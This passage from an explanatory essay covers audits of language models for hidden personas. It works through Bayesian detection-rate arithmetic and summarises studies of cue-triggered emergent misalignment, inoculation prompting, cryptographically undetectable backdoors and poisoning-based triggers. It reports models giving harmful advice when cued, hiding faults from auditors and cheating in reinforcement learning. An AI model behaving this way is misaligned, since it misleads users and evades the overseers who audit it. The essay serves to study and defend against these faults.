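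These results suggest caution about audits that succeed because a model describes its own faults. If an unwanted persona came from examples of bad conduct in the training data, the model may be unable to describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best represents future models and recommend testing auditing tools on all of them.

### How a detection rate turns a clean search into evidence

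Suppose that before a search, a tester puts the probability that a model has an unwanted persona at π. The search detects the persona in a fraction d of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for a fraction f of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a clean search is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are bad, a prior of 10%, and the search raises no false alarms. A search that catches one bad model in three clears all 900 good models and about 67 bad ones, so the probability that a cleared model is bad is 67/967, or about 6.9%. A search that catches nine in ten clears 10 bad models, which lowers the probability to about 1.1%.

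The saboteur test illustrates the difference: the agent alone caught one of the three models, and the human with the agent caught all three. A clean result from the human would still leave some risk. At the lowest detection rate compatible with three successes, 37%, the probability that the model is a saboteur would fall only to 6.6%. If every detection rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, three successes would raise the expected rate to 80%, and a clean search would then lower the probability to about 2.2%.

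False alarms also reduce the value of a clean search. If the search that catches nine in ten bad models also flagged half of the good ones, a model with a clean result would have a 2.2% chance of being bad instead of 1.1%. AuditBench doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because all its models have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Its success rates are useful for comparing tools, but a tester can't put them straight into the formula.

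Repeating a search may add little. Suppose a model has a 10% probability of being bad, and each search catches one bad model in three. If two independent searches find nothing, the probability falls to 4.7%. But if both searches miss the same two thirds of bad models, the first lowers it to 6.9% and repeating the search lowers it no further. This could easily happen with a persona that appears only after a cue that none of the searches contain.

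### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Such cues can arise by accident when a developer tries to repair a model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow training on narrow bad examples. Mixing harmless examples with the bad ones, or training on harmless examples afterwards, made the models look nearly or completely repaired on standard questions. The misconduct came back when the researchers added something to the prompt that resembled the bad training examples.

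The table shows the share of misaligned replies with and without such a cue. The first row is for a single question, and the other rows are averages over eight questions.

| Model and training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | Mention of a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Request to format the answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
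| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Request to format the answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Statement that the request is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue brought back the same broad misconduct, including harmful advice and extreme views, and not only replies about fish or code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model learns both a general tendency to misbehave and one tied to the context of the bad examples, and that the remedies mostly remove the general one. They call the result a conditional persona.

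The evidence is weakest for later training on harmless examples. The rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned replies out of 2,400, mainly to two of the eight questions. The cue still raised the rate about tenfold, but the later training removed nearly all the misconduct that the cue would otherwise have brought out.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, so that the model is less likely to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples in which the assistant answers as Adolf Hitler would, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Models trained without this prompt said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question had the distinctive format of the training examples. Most models trained with it rarely or never did so unless given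 a system prompt, but the prompt used in training raised the rate to nearly 100%.

Other prompts also brought out the persona, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied between training runs, so a prompt asking for funny role-play brought out the persona 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Inoculation prompting was safer when the model learned from its own replies or from examples that included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale fine-tuning and didn't test full reinforcement learning, but they note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude.

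### What a search needs to find such cues

A tester who does not know the training data is unlikely to guess that a request for a Python string would make a model recommend something harmful. Dubiński and colleagues consider an exhaustive search impractical. They suggest either making standard tests as broad as possible or using a tool such as SURF, developed by Murray and colleagues, which uses the structure of the post-training data to look for unintended behaviours. A developer could also take topics, formats and recurring phrases from its own training data and combine each with questions unrelated to the original task.

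Testers can sometimes get the cue for a planted behaviour from the model. In AuditBench, ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. The agent then tried this cue in ordinary conversations and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. This method requires an interface that lets the tester generate the user's turns with the model.

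Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another approach, abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of user queries, rather than exact wordings, that reliably bring out failures of a model's character. It seems well suited to finding a cue such as the sea, which many different messages could mention. A formatting instruction might be harder to find, because people don't usually describe a query by its format.

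Even with the right cue, the tester has to sample enough replies. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned reply, the fishing-trip question takes 33 replies, but a cue that works 0.41% of the time takes about 730. Testing a thousand candidate cues with 730 replies each would take 730,000 replies. The search is easier when similar wordings also work, as they did for the Hitler persona, because the tester can start with a wording that is close to the right one and improve it.

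### Triggers that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that if unforgeable digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier triggers that no efficient test can find by querying it. It also proves that if certain lattice problems are hard to solve, the trainer can hide triggers in some simple networks even from a tester who sees the weights and training data.

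The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and changes its answer only if it is. Finding such an input without the secret key is as hard as forging a signature, and near misses provide no information. The theorem is about classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, but a prompt search would fail for the same reason on a chat model that hid a persona behind this kind of check.

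The proof assumes a trainer who can tamper with the model or with the randomness used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that someone who can only label training examples can't achieve the same secrecy. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every trigger that worked.

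This result is more useful after an incident than in a first search. To reconstruct a trigger, the defender needs examples of inputs that set it off, and a tester whose search has found nothing has none. Kaneko treats detecting a trigger as a separate problem. After an incident, a developer has some examples of the misconduct and wants to know what else would cause it.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

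A detection rate measured on planted behaviours applies to a released model only if that model's faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Two things suggest that natural faults are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways that people can read, whereas a fault that emerges over the whole of training may leave no such trace. Researchers also have to think of the behaviours they plant, and they are likely to think of the same ones when they design the audit.

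Some accidental faults may be easier to find than planted ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained all their models not to confess, and an accidental fault usually wouldn't come with such training. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found ones nobody had planted in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss", according to Anthropic. But this doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others it missed.

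The conditional personas that Dubiński and colleagues studied are closer to natural faults, because the researchers chose the training data but didn't specify the resulting misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat in a realistic reinforcement learning setup. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents. Auditing models like these would give a more realistic detection rate, but a tester who knows the training data would first have to establish which cues bring out the misconduct.

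A developer could also rerun its audit on older models whose faults were discovered only after release. The resulting detection rate would still be too high if the faults users noticed were the more conspicuous ones.

Until there are better measurements, a single detection rate can be very misleading. Suppose a tester starts with a 10% probability that a model has a planted behaviour, split equally between overt faults, which the audit catches nine times in ten, and personas that depend on an unknown cue, which it never catches. If the tester applied the 90% rate to both, the probability after a search that found nothing would be 1.1%. The correct figure is 5.8%, and about nine tenths of that comes from the cue-dependent personas.
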